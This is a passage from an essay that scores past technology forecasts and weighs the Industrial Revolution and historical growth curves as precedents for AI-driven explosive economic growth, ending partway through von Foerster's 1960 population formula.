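Many details are recognisable. Joe Dobson can see his friends when he telephones them, and businessmen hold conferences by television. Jane Dobson shops by television and heats half-cooked frozen steaks in an electronic oven. Offices send letters by fax. Rich people cross the Atlantic in three hours by supersonic plane, while the Dobsons take cheaper jets. Concorde did make the crossing in about three and a half hours. Patients with Parkinson's disease carry a battery-powered device that stimulates their nerves, and by 2000 surgeons were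 in fact implanting electrical stimulators in such patients' brains.

Other details are absurd. Jane cleans the living room with a hose, and the dishes dissolve in hot water after one use. The family keeps a helicopter on the roof. Chemical factories turn old rayon underwear into sweets, and people of 70 look 40. Kaempffert also underestimated some changes. He thought nobody would have flown round the Moon by 2000, but astronauts did so in 1968. He expected nuclear power to be uneconomic in the United States, but it supplied about a fifth of the country's electricity in 2000.

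Kaempffert saw little use for the new computers beyond weather forecasting. The engineer John Lienhard, in the University of Houston's *Fifty Years in the Future*, says forecasting was the only use he saw, but Kaempffert also foresaw automatic control, describing a helicopter factory in which a punched paper roll directs every machine. Nobody in his suburb uses a computer to write, keep records or look anything up. His weather machine solves "thousands of separate equations in a minute", while the fastest computers of 2000 did trillions of calculations a second.

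Lienhard adds that Kaempffert could not have known about the structure of DNA, discovered three years later, or the integrated circuit, invented eight years later. Kaempffert's rule of considering only inventions already under development kept him from wild guesses, but it also made him miss anything that began after 1950.

He didn't foresee that many more women would take paid jobs, a change that needed no new invention. In his imagined suburb, Joe deals with businessmen while Jane cooks, cleans and shops. About a third of American women had a job or were looking for one in 1950, and about 60% did in 2000.

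### Scoring long lists of forecasts

Three writers are too few to judge forecasters in general. A larger sample of forecasts comes from a 1967 book in which Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener of the Hudson Institute, an American think tank, listed 100 innovations as "very likely" by 2000. In *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, Albright (2002) asked a panel of technologists and futurists to rate all 100. The panel judged fewer than half to be good forecasts that came true on time. Luke Muehlhauser, who reviewed the study for the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, thought its method reasonable.

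If "very likely" means a probability of 90%, about 90 of the 100 innovations should have arrived. Only 45 did, so Kahn and Wiener were badly overconfident. Their list could still have been useful. If most people in 1967 would have given each item a 10% chance, getting 45 right would show that Kahn and Wiener knew something others did not. The same result would be poor if most people would have given each item a 60% chance. Nobody recorded those probabilities in 1967, and every later scoring has the same problem.

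For *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine* (2022), Karnofsky commissioned the research firm Arb to score forecasts by the science-fiction writers Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein, using only their non-fiction. Arb collected about a third of that non-fiction and extracted every technology forecast it could find. Scorers marked each forecast correct, incorrect or ambiguous, and rated its difficulty from 1, for something already generally known, to 5, for something that no trend pointed to. The table covers forecasts made at least 30 years ahead. The third and fifth rows are calculated from Karnofsky's counts.

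| Share correct | Asimov | Clarke | Heinlein |
|---|---|---|---|
| All forecasts, leaving out ambiguous ones | 44% of 52 | 47% of 277 | 32% of 60 |
| What technology would be able to do | 73% of 15 | 51% of 167 | 41% of 34 |
| How technology would interact with the economy or culture | 32% of 37 | 40% of 110 | 19% of 26 |
| Difficult forecasts (4 or 5) | 48% of 21 | 58% of 24 | 6% of 17 |
| All forecasts, counting ambiguous ones as wrong | 35% of 66 | 40% of 325 | 28% of 67 |

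Karnofsky found Asimov's record of predictions impressive, Clarke's fairly solid and Heinlein's bad. In 1964 Asimov correctly predicted that by 2014 people would use telephone screens to study documents and read passages from books, and that only unmanned ships would have landed on Mars. He wrongly expected ground vehicles to travel a foot or two above the road. Clarke foresaw that satellites would let people contact friends anywhere on Earth without knowing their friends' location, but in 1949 he had wrongly predicted robot explorers all over Mars by 1983.

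Karnofsky had a stake in the answer, since he argues that advanced AI could make this the most important century in history and wanted to know whether such long-range claims deserve attention. He acknowledged that there is no clear standard for a good score and that he did not always agree with Arb's marks. The scores also depend on the scorer. In *Automating Arb's Big Three Report*, Spicer had a language model extract and score the forecasts in one newspaper article by Asimov. The model and Arb gave the same score to seven of the ten forecasts they had in common.

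### Why Kurzweil scores anywhere from 7% to 86%

Ray Kurzweil has judged 127 of his 147 forecasts for 2009 (86%) to be correct or essentially correct. Armstrong (2013), in *Assessing Kurzweil*, asked volunteers to check 172 forecasts for the same year from Kurzweil's 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. A 2020 follow-up examined the book's forecasts for 2019. The programmer Dan Luu reviewed a Wikipedia list of Kurzweil's forecasts that an admirer had cited as proof of the 86% figure.

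| Scorer | Forecasts | What counted as a success | Successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil | 147, for 2009 | Correct, or off by a year or two | 86% |
| Armstrong's nine volunteers | 172, for 2009 | True or weakly true | 42% |
| A second group of volunteers | The same 172 | True or weakly true | 30% |
| Volunteers in 2020 | 105, for 2019 | True or weakly true | About 24% |
| Luu | The Wikipedia list | True as written | 7% |

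Part of the disagreement is about how to count partly correct forecasts. Karnofsky counts forecasts rated "weakly true" together with those rated "true" and calls Kurzweil's record somewhere between mediocre and fine. Luu objects that this overstates Kurzweil's accuracy, because a forecast that is only weakly true is false as written.

The scorers also divided the text differently. Kurzweil wrote that intelligent roads would be in use, mainly for long journeys, and that local roads would still be mostly conventional. One of Armstrong's volunteers marked the first half false and the second half true. The passage scores 50% if it is counted as two forecasts, but is wrong if counted as one. Vague wording also makes scoring harder. A reader of Armstrong's article noticed that Kurzweil seems to call a technology "common" once people can buy it, even if few do.

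Kurzweil's own estimate of his success rate is the hardest to defend. Two groups of volunteers each checked the same 172 forecasts and found success rates less than half as high as his, even when they counted weakly true forecasts as successes. Luu's 7% is a fair result for a strict rule, but it isn't directly comparable with Arb's figures for Asimov and Clarke, which are based on different rules and kinds of forecast.

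For the other futurists in his review, Luu started from Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists to avoid choosing people he already thought good or bad. Many had been too vague to score or had written about dates still to come. Of the rest, the physicist Michio Kaku scored 3% and the business writer Patrick Dixon 10%. Luu blames the low scores on a shallow understanding of the subjects, a habit of explaining everything by one big idea, and a failure to study past mistakes.

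Luu also looked at people with deep knowledge of their field. The software engineer Steve Yegge got about half of nine forecasts right, and Microsoft's leaders in the 1990s described the rise of the internet with what Luu calls "uncanny accuracy". Expertise probably helps, but Luu's evidence about who forecasts well is much weaker than his evidence that futurists do badly. He admits that he chose the successful forecasters from memory, and Yegge was mostly looking only five to ten years ahead.

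### Which kinds of forecast went wrong

Arb's results support the common view that people foresee devices better than their social effects. Across the three writers, 51% of forecasts about what technology could do were right, compared with 35% of those about its interaction with the economy or culture.

Some of the gap in accuracy between forecasts of devices and forecasts of their effects is unavoidable, because a forecast of effects can usually come true only if the device arrives and people use it as expected. If half of the predicted devices arrive, and a writer is right about the effects of 70% of those, only 35% of the forecasts of effects will succeed. A writer could therefore understand people fairly well and still predict effects less accurately than devices. Wells is a partial exception, since he described the spread of cities better than he described aeroplanes.

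Another common view is that forecasters expected too much progress in transport and energy and too little in information. This fits the 1960s well. Kay (1998), in *The future is not what it used to be*, reviewed the Hudson Institute's work and found that it had expected far more progress in transport, new materials and drugs than occurred. Only in electronics did progress outrun the earlier trend. About 80% of Kahn and Wiener's forecasts in computing and communications succeeded, against less than half in every other field. This is consistent with Kay's finding, because a forecaster can be right that a computer will do something and still greatly underestimate how cheap and common computers will become. Albright thought that computing and communications forecasts did better because falling costs let more people experiment, which kept the trend going.

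The pattern is much weaker in Watkins's forecasts from 1900. He expected too much of trains and ships and far too little of aircraft, and his best forecasts were about communications. The pattern also does not fit Kaempffert on nuclear power, or Kurzweil, who expected far too much from computers. In *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, Kurzweil predicted that by 2019 phone calls would routinely include three-dimensional images projected into the eye. Every volunteer who assessed that forecast in the 2020 exercise marked it false.

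A better explanation may be that people expect too much from whatever has recently improved fastest. Speed was rising quickly when Kaempffert and Kahn wrote, as was computing power when Kurzweil wrote. Only a handful of cases support this explanation. Correcting for earlier mistakes does not reliably help. According to Luu, the physicist Gerard O'Neill noticed that older writers had underestimated spaceflight, so he predicted around 1980 that there would be many space colonies by about 2010.

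Writers have continued to underestimate information technology. In *Predictions for 2050*, published in January 2022, ten months before ChatGPT's release, Slime Mold Time Mold extended current trends and thought 2050 might have "even decent chatbots".

### Old technology that stayed in use

Forecasters were often most wrong about what would disappear. Watkins predicted the end of horses, home kitchens and streetcars. Kaempffert thought that by 2000 wood, brick and stone would be too expensive for houses and that only a few old people would remember cooking as an art.

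The historian David Edgerton argued in *The Shock of the Old* (2006) that people mistakenly judge the technology of a past period by what was new in it, when most people at the time were using older things. His best-known example is that horses contributed more to Nazi conquest than the V-2 rocket did. Germany invaded the Soviet Union in 1941 with at least 600,000 horses. It first fired V-2s at enemy cities in September 1944, when it was already retreating.

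Edgerton's argument is a reason to doubt that each generation's world would have astonished the one before. People in 1900 could have imagined more of the transport of 1950 than is often assumed. A car had already killed a pedestrian in New York in 1899, and the first Zeppelin airship flew in 1900. Much of what surrounded people in 1950 or 2000 would also have been familiar to their grandparents, including brick houses, bicycles, railways and paper.

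But counting what people use reveals little about what will matter later. Anyone who ranked weapons by their use in 1944 would have put the V-2 near the bottom. That ranking would have been right about the war, but over the next twenty years engineers developed rockets of that kind into nuclear missiles and satellite launchers. Edgerton's method also measures how much of the old world remains, not how strange the new part is. A house in 2000 could have the same walls, chairs and kettle as in 1950, along with a home computer, which Kaempffert never imagined.

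### How much a good forecast proves

The claim that 2050 is harder to foresee from 1950 than 1950 was from 1850 compares two centuries, and none of these forecasts covers either one. Watkins wrote about 1900 to 2000 and Kaempffert about 1950 to 2000. Testing the claim would require scoring forecasts made in 1850 and 1950 by the same rule, which can't be finished until 2050. The existing scores show only that well-informed people have foreseen a fair amount over 30 to 100 years and have also predicted a great deal that never happened.

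Judgments of how well earlier writers did may be biased, because the forecasts people remember are not a random sample. The Saturday Evening Post (2011) observed that most are soon forgotten, and Watkins is famous partly because some of his came true. Selection can also favor failures, since absurd ones are fun to reprint. The historian Peter Turchin looked at *The Future That Never Was*, a collection of forecasts from *Popular Mechanics*, and found that only some had failed spectacularly. Arb and Luu reduced the problem by choosing forecasters before looking for their forecasts, but they still chose well-known people.

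Readers can also credit writers with predictions they never made. Some people say the architect Buckminster Fuller predicted Bitcoin, because he expected an accounting system that would measure wealth as energy and Bitcoin takes energy to produce. Luu listened to the whole interview and found that Fuller's system had almost nothing in common with Bitcoin.

Finally, someone can predict a device correctly without understanding the world it will help create. In 1998 Dixon foresaw that telephone lines would become much cheaper, and concluded that homes would have many of them by 2005. Watkins described television half a century before most families owned one, but he expected theatre audiences to watch coronations and battles on it. His readers could have understood the machine, but nothing he wrote would have prepared them for families watching it at home for several hours a day.

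## The Industrial Revolution as a precedent for sudden growth

Watkins, Wells and Kaempffert had all seen new machines change the world, so they expected more such change. People in 1700 had much less reason to expect it. The economist Brad DeLong has suggested that Cicero, a Roman politician of the first century BC, might have felt more or less at home with Thomas Jefferson in Virginia. The economist Matt Clancy (2026), in *Is the Industrial Revolution a good precedent for explosive economic growth today?*, puts growth in British income per person at about 0.07% a year from 1252 to 1652, which made people a third richer in four centuries. From 1850 to 1913, income per person grew about 1.02% a year and nearly doubled in 63 years.

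In 1700, no known country had sustained income growth close to the rate that followed the Industrial Revolution. A forecaster who dismissed such growth because it was unprecedented would have been wrong. People who expect AI to speed up growth cite the Industrial Revolution mainly for this reason. It is also the best-documented case of a lasting rise in the growth rate. How much it supports their argument depends on how suddenly growth rose and what would count as an equivalent rise today.

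### Why Britain's takeoff looks slower than it once did

Historians used to see the Industrial Revolution as a sharp break. In 1960 the American economist Walt Rostow dated Britain's "take-off" to the two decades after 1783, and figures that Phyllis Deane and W. A. Cole published two years later seemed to support him. In the 1980s the economic historians Nicholas Crafts and Knick Harley, working first separately and then together, recalculated British output and found that it had grown much more gradually.

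| Yearly growth in British output per person | Deane and Cole (1962) | Crafts (1985) |
|---|---|---|
| 1700–1760 | 0.45% | 0.3% |
| 1760–1780 | about 0 | about 0 |
| 1780–1801 | 1.08% | 0.35% |
| 1801–1831 | 1.61% | 0.52% |

At Deane and Cole's rates, output per person doubles between 1780 and 1831. At Crafts's rates, it rises by about a quarter.

Part of the correction concerned cotton. Harley showed that an older index of industrial production gave cotton too much weight too early, which overstated industrial growth. Cotton mills grew extraordinarily fast, but the whole cotton trade produced less than 3% of the value added by British industry in 1770, rising to more than a fifth by 1831. Suppose that cotton output grows 8% a year and the rest of industry grows 1%. If cotton is 3% of industry, industry as a whole grows 1.2% a year, but a statistician who gives cotton a weight of 20% would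 calculate 2.4%.

Historians also disagreed about how widely better methods spread. Deirdre McCloskey estimated that British productivity grew 1.19% a year from 1780 to 1860, while Crafts estimated 0.71% and Harley 0.55%. Most of the gap between McCloskey's and Harley's estimates comes from the large group of trades outside textiles, iron, transport and farming. McCloskey credited those trades with 0.55 percentage points of growth a year and Harley with 0.02. Harley's figures imply that a few industries changed quickly while the rest of the economy changed slowly. Peter Temin objected in 1997 that Britain also exported many other manufactured goods, which would be odd if only cotton and iron had improved.

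Later work by Stephen Broadberry and colleagues raised the growth figures somewhat, but not enough to support the older account of a sudden takeoff. Even so, Gregory Clark's *The Industrial Revolution* describes a decisive break, with efficiency growth in England rising from close to zero to close to 1% a year, seemingly within 50 years of 1800. Clark and Crafts can both be right, because fifty years is most of a lifetime but very short next to the thousands of years of near-stagnation before it. The start is also hard to date. Roots of Progress' *The flywheel* traces it to improvements in English farming at least a century earlier, and traces those to the growth of London from the mid-1500s.

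Britain's fastest growth during the Industrial Revolution would not seem fast now. According to *The Industrial Revolution Was Slower Than You Think* (Rinehart, 2026), total British output grew 2.3% a year in its strongest period, when Charles Dickens and Karl Marx were writing in London. Total American output grew 2.2% a year from 2000 to 2025. Britain's population was growing faster, at about 1.3% a year against 0.8% for the United States, so its output per person grew more slowly, at about 1% a year against about 1.4%. Americans tend to regard their recent growth as disappointing.

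AI Impacts, a research project that looks for historical precedents for AI, has used a stricter test of suddenness. An economy meets it by, for example, doubling in ten years without ever having doubled in forty, rather than speeding up gradually by doubling in forty years, then thirty, then twenty. *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* reports that world output has probably sped up this abruptly only in prehistory, between 10,000 and 3,000 BC. The Industrial Revolution does not meet the test, but it began in one country and took more than a century to reach most others, so a test on world output is bound to make it look more gradual.

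### A new engine in 1712 and a good one much later

Joel Mokyr's *The Lever of Riches* (1990) distinguishes macroinventions, which are rare, radically new ideas without clear precedent, from microinventions, the many small improvements that make those ideas cheaper, more reliable and useful in more places. Some microinventions in the steam engine came long after the original macroinvention.

Thomas Newcomen built the first successful steam engine for pumping out a mine in 1712, near Dudley in the English Midlands. It filled a cylinder with steam and cooled the steam with a spray of water, so the pressure of the air outside pushed the piston down. The spray also chilled the cylinder, and the steam for the next stroke had to heat it again. The engine burned so much coal that it was economical mainly at coal mines, where fuel cost almost nothing.

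An early Newcomen engine used about 45 pounds of coal to deliver one horsepower for an hour. In the 1770s the engineer John Smeaton cut this to about 18 pounds by testing different proportions, without changing the principle. James Watt halved that to about 9 by condensing the steam in a separate vessel so that the cylinder stayed hot. He patented this in 1769, but his first commercial engines did not run until 1776. In Cornwall, where coal was expensive, mine engineers adopted steam at higher pressure and by the 1830s had reached about 3 pounds. Fuel efficiency improved about fifteenfold in 120 years, an average of a little over 2% a year, although the gains came in uneven steps.

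Steam was a minor source of power for most of the Industrial Revolution. In 1800 British steam engines supplied about 35,000 horsepower, less than a third as much as waterwheels. By 1870 they supplied about two million. Crafts calculated in 2004 that steam added about 0.01 percentage points to annual growth in output per worker between 1760 and 1800, and about 0.4 points between 1850 and 1870. Although the steam engine was invented suddenly, its effect on growth peaked about 150 years later.

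Earlier macroinventions, such as the water mill, the horse collar and the printing press, each changed an industry, but improvement then slowed or stopped. Mokyr thinks small improvements continued after 1760 because scientists, engineers and craftsmen were sharing a growing body of useful knowledge. If he is right, the Industrial Revolution was unusual because progress continued, which nobody could have seen in any single year.

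### Whether an equal step today means 3% or 30%

British growth rose about fifteenfold, from 0.07% to 1.02% a year. The same proportional rise would take a rich country from 2% growth a year to about 30%, and incomes would double in less than three years. Some people expect growth on that scale from AI. *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* (Moll and Imas, 2026) quotes Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, as saying that AI could push growth to 10–15% a year, and the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner as writing of 30% "and beyond".

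Clancy argues that the ratio is misleading because the starting rate was so close to zero. Ten times 0.07% is only 0.7%, and single years with that much growth were fairly common at the start of the Industrial Revolution, when a good harvest was often enough to produce one. Ten times today's long-run average would be about 20%, and years like that are much rarer. Someone in 1700 had therefore already lived through years of "tenfold" growth, which almost nobody in a rich country today has experienced.

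He proposes comparing the rise with the normal year-to-year variation in growth, measured by its standard deviation, which is how widely figures typically spread around their average. He subtracts the old growth rate from the new one, which gives 0.95 percentage points, and divides this by the standard deviation of yearly growth before the change. He then multiplies the result by the standard deviation of yearly growth today and adds that to today's rate.

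To illustrate with invented round numbers, if yearly growth before industrialization had a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, a rise of 0.95 points was about a fifth of a standard deviation. If the standard deviation today is 3 points, a fifth of it is about 0.6 points, so an equivalent rise would take growth from 2% to 2.6%. Clancy's data give a rise to about 2.8%.

| What stays the same as in the Industrial Revolution | Growth in a rich country now growing 2% a year | Years for income to double |
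|---|---|---|
| Percentage points added | about 3% | 24 |
| Standard deviations added (Clancy) | 2.8% | 25 |
| Ratio of new growth to old | about 30% | under 3 |

One year of fast growth is very different from a century of it. Growth of 0.7% after a bad harvest only returns people to where they were, while 1% a year for a century makes them 2.7 times as rich. This weakens Clancy's point that fast years were familiar, since no one in 1700 had seen fast growth persist. But it need not change his estimate of 2.8%. If each year's growth is independent of the last, average growth over a hundred years varies only a tenth as much as growth in a single year. This reduction is the same for both periods, so it cancels out and the invented example still gives 2.6%.

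The estimate rises if good and bad years cancelled out more completely before industrialization than they do now. They probably did, because harvests recover. Suppose that income before 1700 typically strayed about 10% from a level line. Average growth over a century would then have had a standard deviation of only about 0.14 points, and a rise of 0.95 points would be nearly seven standard deviations. Modern century averages vary by 0.3 points, so a rise of the same number of standard deviations today would add about 2 points and take growth to 4%. Correcting for errors in medieval records would also raise the estimate, because those errors make early growth look more variable than it was and the step look smaller. Clancy's 2.8% may therefore be too low, but reasonable corrections leave it far below 20%.

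Ordinary variation in economic growth is a poor guide to the size of a change with a new cause, just as a river's daily rise and fall is a poor guide to how high the water will stand once someone builds a dam. Coefficient Giving's *Could advanced AI drive explosive economic growth?* describes such a cause. If AI systems can replace workers very effectively, more machines produce more output, which funds still more machines. Most standard growth models predict explosive growth when economists add that assumption. The paper also argues, more modestly, that growth has risen greatly over history for reasons nobody fully understands, so we should assign some probability to a further rise.

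Clancy's analysis removes much of the support that the Industrial Revolution seemed to give the argument about machines, but it doesn't affect the argument itself. Anyone who forecasts 20% growth therefore has to defend the mechanism directly. Moll and Imas accept that AI's capabilities are already exploding, but they think growth above 10% is extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years because those capabilities take a long time to affect output. They consider 4–5% more reasonable.

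The economist Diane Coyle discusses Anthropic's scenarios of 2.4%, 5.4% and 15.4% annual growth in *Why we won't live in an 'AI economy'* (Bennett School of Public Policy, 2026). She notes that the spread of broadband internet added about one percentage point to American growth in the late 1990s. The whole Industrial Revolution raised the growth of British incomes by about as much, but the American boost lasted only a few years.

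### Hanson's three speeds of growth

Robin Hanson, who took part in the 1998 exchange about the Singularity, reads the record very differently. In *Long-Run Growth Trends* (June 1998), he suggested that within about 50 years, or by about 2048, the world economy might move to a faster kind of growth, doubling every one month to four years.

Hanson made the full argument in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998, revised until 2000). He extended DeLong's estimates of world output back to two million BC and fitted a formula to them. He found that three periods of exponential growth, which he called modes, described the whole record well. The table shows the version he preferred.

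| Growth mode | World output doubles every | When it becomes dominant | Speed compared with the previous mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 2 million BC | – |
| Farming | 909 years | about 4900 BC | about 250 times |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 2020 | about 145 times |
| A possible next mode | 1.3 to 2.3 weeks | between 2067 and 2120 on one assumption | about 150 to 240 times |

In Hanson's formula, the change from one mode to the next can be quick or slow. If *x* is the output of the old mode and *y* that of the new one, total output is (*x*ᵃ + *y*ᵃ)^(1/*a*). When *a* is 1, the two are added. The larger *a* is, the more completely the new mode replaces the old. For farming, the estimated *a* was 2.4, so by the time farming produced twice as much as hunting, it determined 84% of the growth rate. For industry, *a* was only 0.094, so at the same two-to-one lead it determined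 just 52% of the growth rate, and even a thousandfold lead would raise this only to about 66%.

Hanson found a sharp change from hunting to farming and a slow, smooth one from farming to industry. His explanation was that farmers and hunters compete for the same land and labour, whereas better farming frees workers for factories and factories supply better tools to farms. His fit to the Industrial Revolution is evidence against the claim that growth always changes abruptly, though people sometimes cite his work to support it.

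To forecast the next mode, Hanson assumed that it would be faster than industry by about as much as earlier modes were faster than their predecessors. One of his three ratios compares human hunters with the growth of animal brains over 550 million years. Dividing industry's doubling time of 6.3 years by each ratio gives doubling times of one to two weeks. In his illustration, people first notice the new mode in 2041, and by 2047 it has multiplied the economy by a larger factor than all earlier growth since two million BC. He called the forecast fantastic, but added that forecasts of farming or industry would once have seemed just as fantastic.

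The close agreement between the three doubling times is much less impressive than it looks, because only two of the 54 data points cover the time before about 10,000 BC, which is more than 99% of the period. When Hanson assumed that the industrial mode would multiply output by as much as hunting or farming had, the next mode was due in 1976 or 1996, but it didn't arrive in either year. He got the later dates in the table by counting growth in another way.

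Hanson also tested his models by fitting them only to data up to 1900. One model, a sum of four exponential terms, predicted that output would grow 35-fold in the 20th century, close to the actual 37-fold. The model he preferred predicted 22-fold growth because it put the arrival of industry at 2060. He concluded that estimates of timing are less reliable than estimates of growth rates.

The first twenty years after the preferred model was revised provide another test. The model has the two modes contributing equally in 2020, so growth should be halfway between the slow rate of farming and the 11.6% a year at which output doubles every 6.3 years. That is about 5.7%, but world output was growing about 3% a year just before the pandemic. The model failed this test, although a faster mode could still come later.

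Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth* describes the main alternative, that growth has accelerated continuously rather than in separate modes. Mathematical models of this kind predict infinite output at a finite date. AI Impacts gives them some support in *Was the industrial revolution a drastic departure from historic trends?* (2020), where a rough plot puts the Industrial Revolution almost exactly on the earlier trend, although AI Impacts has not studied the question closely. Ben Garfinkel, in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, finds less reason to expect a future explosion than these models suggest, and considers it plausible that the Industrial Revolution was a phase transition, like water turning to ice. Critics of this reading reply that a model with three modes has more adjustable parameters than a single accelerating curve, so a good fit is weaker evidence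 for it.

### The odds of living through another one

Freddie deBoer rejects forecasts of another such change partly on the grounds that human psychology leads people to overestimate the importance of their own time. DeBoer suspects that those who predict upheaval want their times to matter because they want to matter themselves. People in many generations have believed that a great change was coming, and most were wrong. That is a good reason to give little weight to anyone's feeling that the present is special, but not to discount evidence that doesn't depend on that feeling, such as the output figures.

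Scott Alexander uses those figures to estimate a roughly 30% chance of another change as large as farming or industry. For questions such as when the greatest playwright lived, he thinks it is right to count people instead of growth. That gives the present a smaller share, because only about 7% of all the people who have ever lived are alive today. As a rough check on the 30%, he notes in *Contra DeBoer On Temporal Copernicanism* that the Industrial Revolution was only three or four lifetimes ago.

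Hanson's data imply that world output has doubled about 18 times in the past 300,000 years. It tripled during deBoer's life, which is about 1.6 doublings, or 9% of the total, compared with the 20% Alexander started from. With two past revolutions, the chance that at least one falls in a stretch with 9% of the doublings is about 17%.

But deBoer was only in his forties when Alexander wrote. Over an eighty-year life, the same pace of growth would produce about three doublings, which brings the chance back to about 30%. Alexander expected choices like these to change his answer by no more than a factor of two or three. The figure is too uncertain to support a confident forecast of upheaval, but even 17% is far too high to dismiss the idea as absurd.

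Some writers make a stronger claim than the one Alexander tested. In *Are we living at the hinge of history?*, the philosopher William MacAskill quotes Derek Parfit, also a philosopher, who said, "We live during the hinge of history." Parfit meant that humanity must survive the next few centuries to have a long future. MacAskill doubts that the present is the most influential time ever, partly because so many people may live after it. His doubt does not count against a third revolution on the scale of farming or industry, since history could contain several more.

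Forecasters and AI experts give very different odds of sudden growth. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked 89 superforecasters, people with excellent forecasting records, and 80 AI experts how likely the world economy was to grow more than 15% in any year before 2100. According to Asterisk Magazine's *Why can't technologists and economists agree on AI?* (2026), the median superforecaster initially said 5% and the median expert said 25%. After the two groups exchanged arguments for months, with rewards for understanding the other side, the experts' median was unchanged and the superforecasters' had fallen to 2.5%. A later group of 22 people each spent 20 to 80 hours on their opponents' arguments and did not converge either.

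Asterisk Magazine concludes that the arguments are too weak to change people's initial views. In *Macrohistory in Six Facts*, the economist Basil Halperin shows how good data can lead people to expect either steady growth or another acceleration, depending on whether they look at the past 150 years or the past million. American income per person has grown about 2% a year for 150 years, through the arrival of electricity, cars and computers. But world output once took about 100,000 years to double and now takes about 35.

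### Comparisons that end well

The economic historian Adam Tooze (2026), in *Chartbook 477 Against historic normalization*, distrusts this use of history altogether. He thinks people who are uncertain about the present look for a historical parallel and usually choose one with a reassuring end. They compare today's politics with fascism, which lost, or today's arms races with the Cold War, which the world survived. He argues that this comfort is stronger because it is unstated, and that it leads people to underestimate how dangerous and new their situation is.

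People cite the Industrial Revolution to show that societies adapt to new machines. Tooze does not discuss it, but this use of it fits his description well. The economic historian Robert Allen found that British output per worker rose 46% between 1780 and 1840, while real wages rose only 12%. Weavers who worked at home on handlooms did far worse than the average because power looms drove down the price of their cloth, and many of them died before society had adapted. A whole trade could be ruined even at the slow growth rates that Crafts and Harley calculated.

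Tooze's warning applies less well to people who cite the same period as a precedent for explosive growth, because their conclusion is hardly soothing. One of his readers also objected that a situation can be new and still be explained. Tooze himself explains part of what he finds new about AI by contrasting it with the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the atomic bomb. He points out that borrowed money and the hope of enormous private fortunes drive AI, and cites a colleague's remark that cancelling the bomb would not have caused a stock market crash.

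That objection to the comparison with the bomb is sound, but the 19th century offers a closer parallel. In the 1840s British investors put so much money into railway companies that construction took about 7% of national income in 1847. Share prices had already begun to collapse by then, and many families lost their savings. The companies still finished thousands of miles of track, much of which carries trains today, but Tooze tells his readers to distrust this kind of ending.

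## Growth curves that were supposed to reach infinity

Population and output grew faster and faster over thousands of years, and several writers have extrapolated that acceleration to find where it ends. The historian Henry Adams arrived at 1921, three researchers at the University of Illinois at 13 November 2026, and Ray Kurzweil at 2045. The first two dates had passed by December 2026. Only the Illinois researchers used a curve that reaches infinity. Some people who expect AI to speed up growth again now cite the reason that curve failed.

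### Adams on coal and square roots

Adams measured progress by power. In *A Law of Acceleration* (1904), he estimated that the useful power people got from coal had doubled every ten years between 1840 and 1900, a 64-fold increase. Engines got three or four times as much power from a ton of coal in 1900 as in 1840, so the tonnage of coal had to rise only 16- to 21-fold. He checked the rate against steamships. In 1905 a traveller could cross the ocean on a steamship with 30,000-horsepower engines. Halving that every ten years gives 234 horsepower for 1835, which Adams thought accurate enough.

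Henry Adams expected the Americans of 2000 to control "unlimited power", to think in "complexities unimaginable to an earlier mind", and to find the 19th century as childlike as the fourth. At the rate he projected, useful power would have risen about a thousandfold during the 20th century. World energy use rose about tenfold, and efficiency gains fell far short of making up the difference.

The end date comes from a later essay, *The Rule of Phase Applied to History* (1909). Adams borrowed the idea of a phase from chemistry, where ice, water and steam are phases of one substance. He supposed that human thought also passes through phases, and each phase's length in years is the square root of the previous one's. The Mechanical Phase had lasted 300 years, from 1600 to 1900, so the Religious Phase before it must have lasted 90,000. An Electric Phase of about seventeen and a half years would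 end in 1917. An Ethereal Phase of about four years would bring thought "to the limit of its possibilities" in 1921.

Adams's main answer was 1921, but he added that the limit would come in about 2025 if the Mechanical Phase ran for another hundred years. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) treats him as a forerunner of today's forecasters and gives his date as 2025 or earlier. That is accurate, but it makes him look more prescient than he was.

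The square-root rule is also basically flawed because its results depend on the unit of time. The square root of 300 years is about 17 years, but 300 years is also 30 decades, whose square root is about 5.5 decades, or 55 years. If Adams had counted in decades, the limit would have fallen in 1978, and if in days, it would have arrived in less than a year. He did invite physicists to correct his numbers, and allowed that thought might stand still once it reached its limit.

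### Why some growth reaches infinity

A quantity that grows by a constant percentage always takes the same time to double. If one doubling takes 35 years, a million doublings take 35 million years. The quantity becomes enormous, but it is still finite on any given date.

If a quantity's growth rate rises in proportion to its size, each doubling takes half as long as the one before. Slate Star Codex's *1960*, a post by Scott Alexander, gives the example of a population that starts at 100 million in AD 1 and first takes 1,000 years to double. It reaches 200 million in 1000, 400 million in 1500, 800 million in 1750 and 1.6 billion in 1875. If this pattern continued forever, the intervals of 1,000, 500, 250, 125 years and so on would add up to 2,000 years, so the population would reach infinity around AD 2000.

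If a population of size *N* has a growth rate of *aN*, it grows by *aN* × *N*, or *aN*², a year. The solution is *N* = 1 / (*a* × (*T* − *t*)), where *t* is the current date and *T* is a date that depends on the starting size. As *t* approaches *T*, the bottom of the fraction approaches zero and *N* grows without limit, a pattern called hyperbolic growth.

A population can reach infinity in a finite time even if its growth rate rises more slowly than its size. Suppose that each doubling of the population raises the growth rate by only a tenth. Each doubling then takes 1/1.1 as long as the last, and an infinite number of doublings takes only eleven times as long as the first.

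But a rising growth rate does not always make a quantity infinite in a finite time. If growth is 1% a year during the first doubling, 2% during the second, 3% during the third, and so on, the first three doublings take about 70, 35 and 23 years. The intervals keep shrinking, but their sum has no upper limit, so the quantity never becomes infinite.

### Friday, 13 November 2026

*Doomsday* (von Foerster, Mora and Amiot, 1960) applied hyperbolic growth to the human population. Biologists usually assume that crowding slows growth, because animals compete for food. The physicist Heinz von Foerster and his colleagues argued that people are different because they can communicate. They can form coalitions against nature, so a larger population may live better and grow faster.

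The researchers collected 24 estimates of world population, from the time of Christ to 1958, and looked for the hyperbola that fitted them best. They got:

world population = 1.79 × 10¹¹ ÷ (2026.87 − year)^0.99

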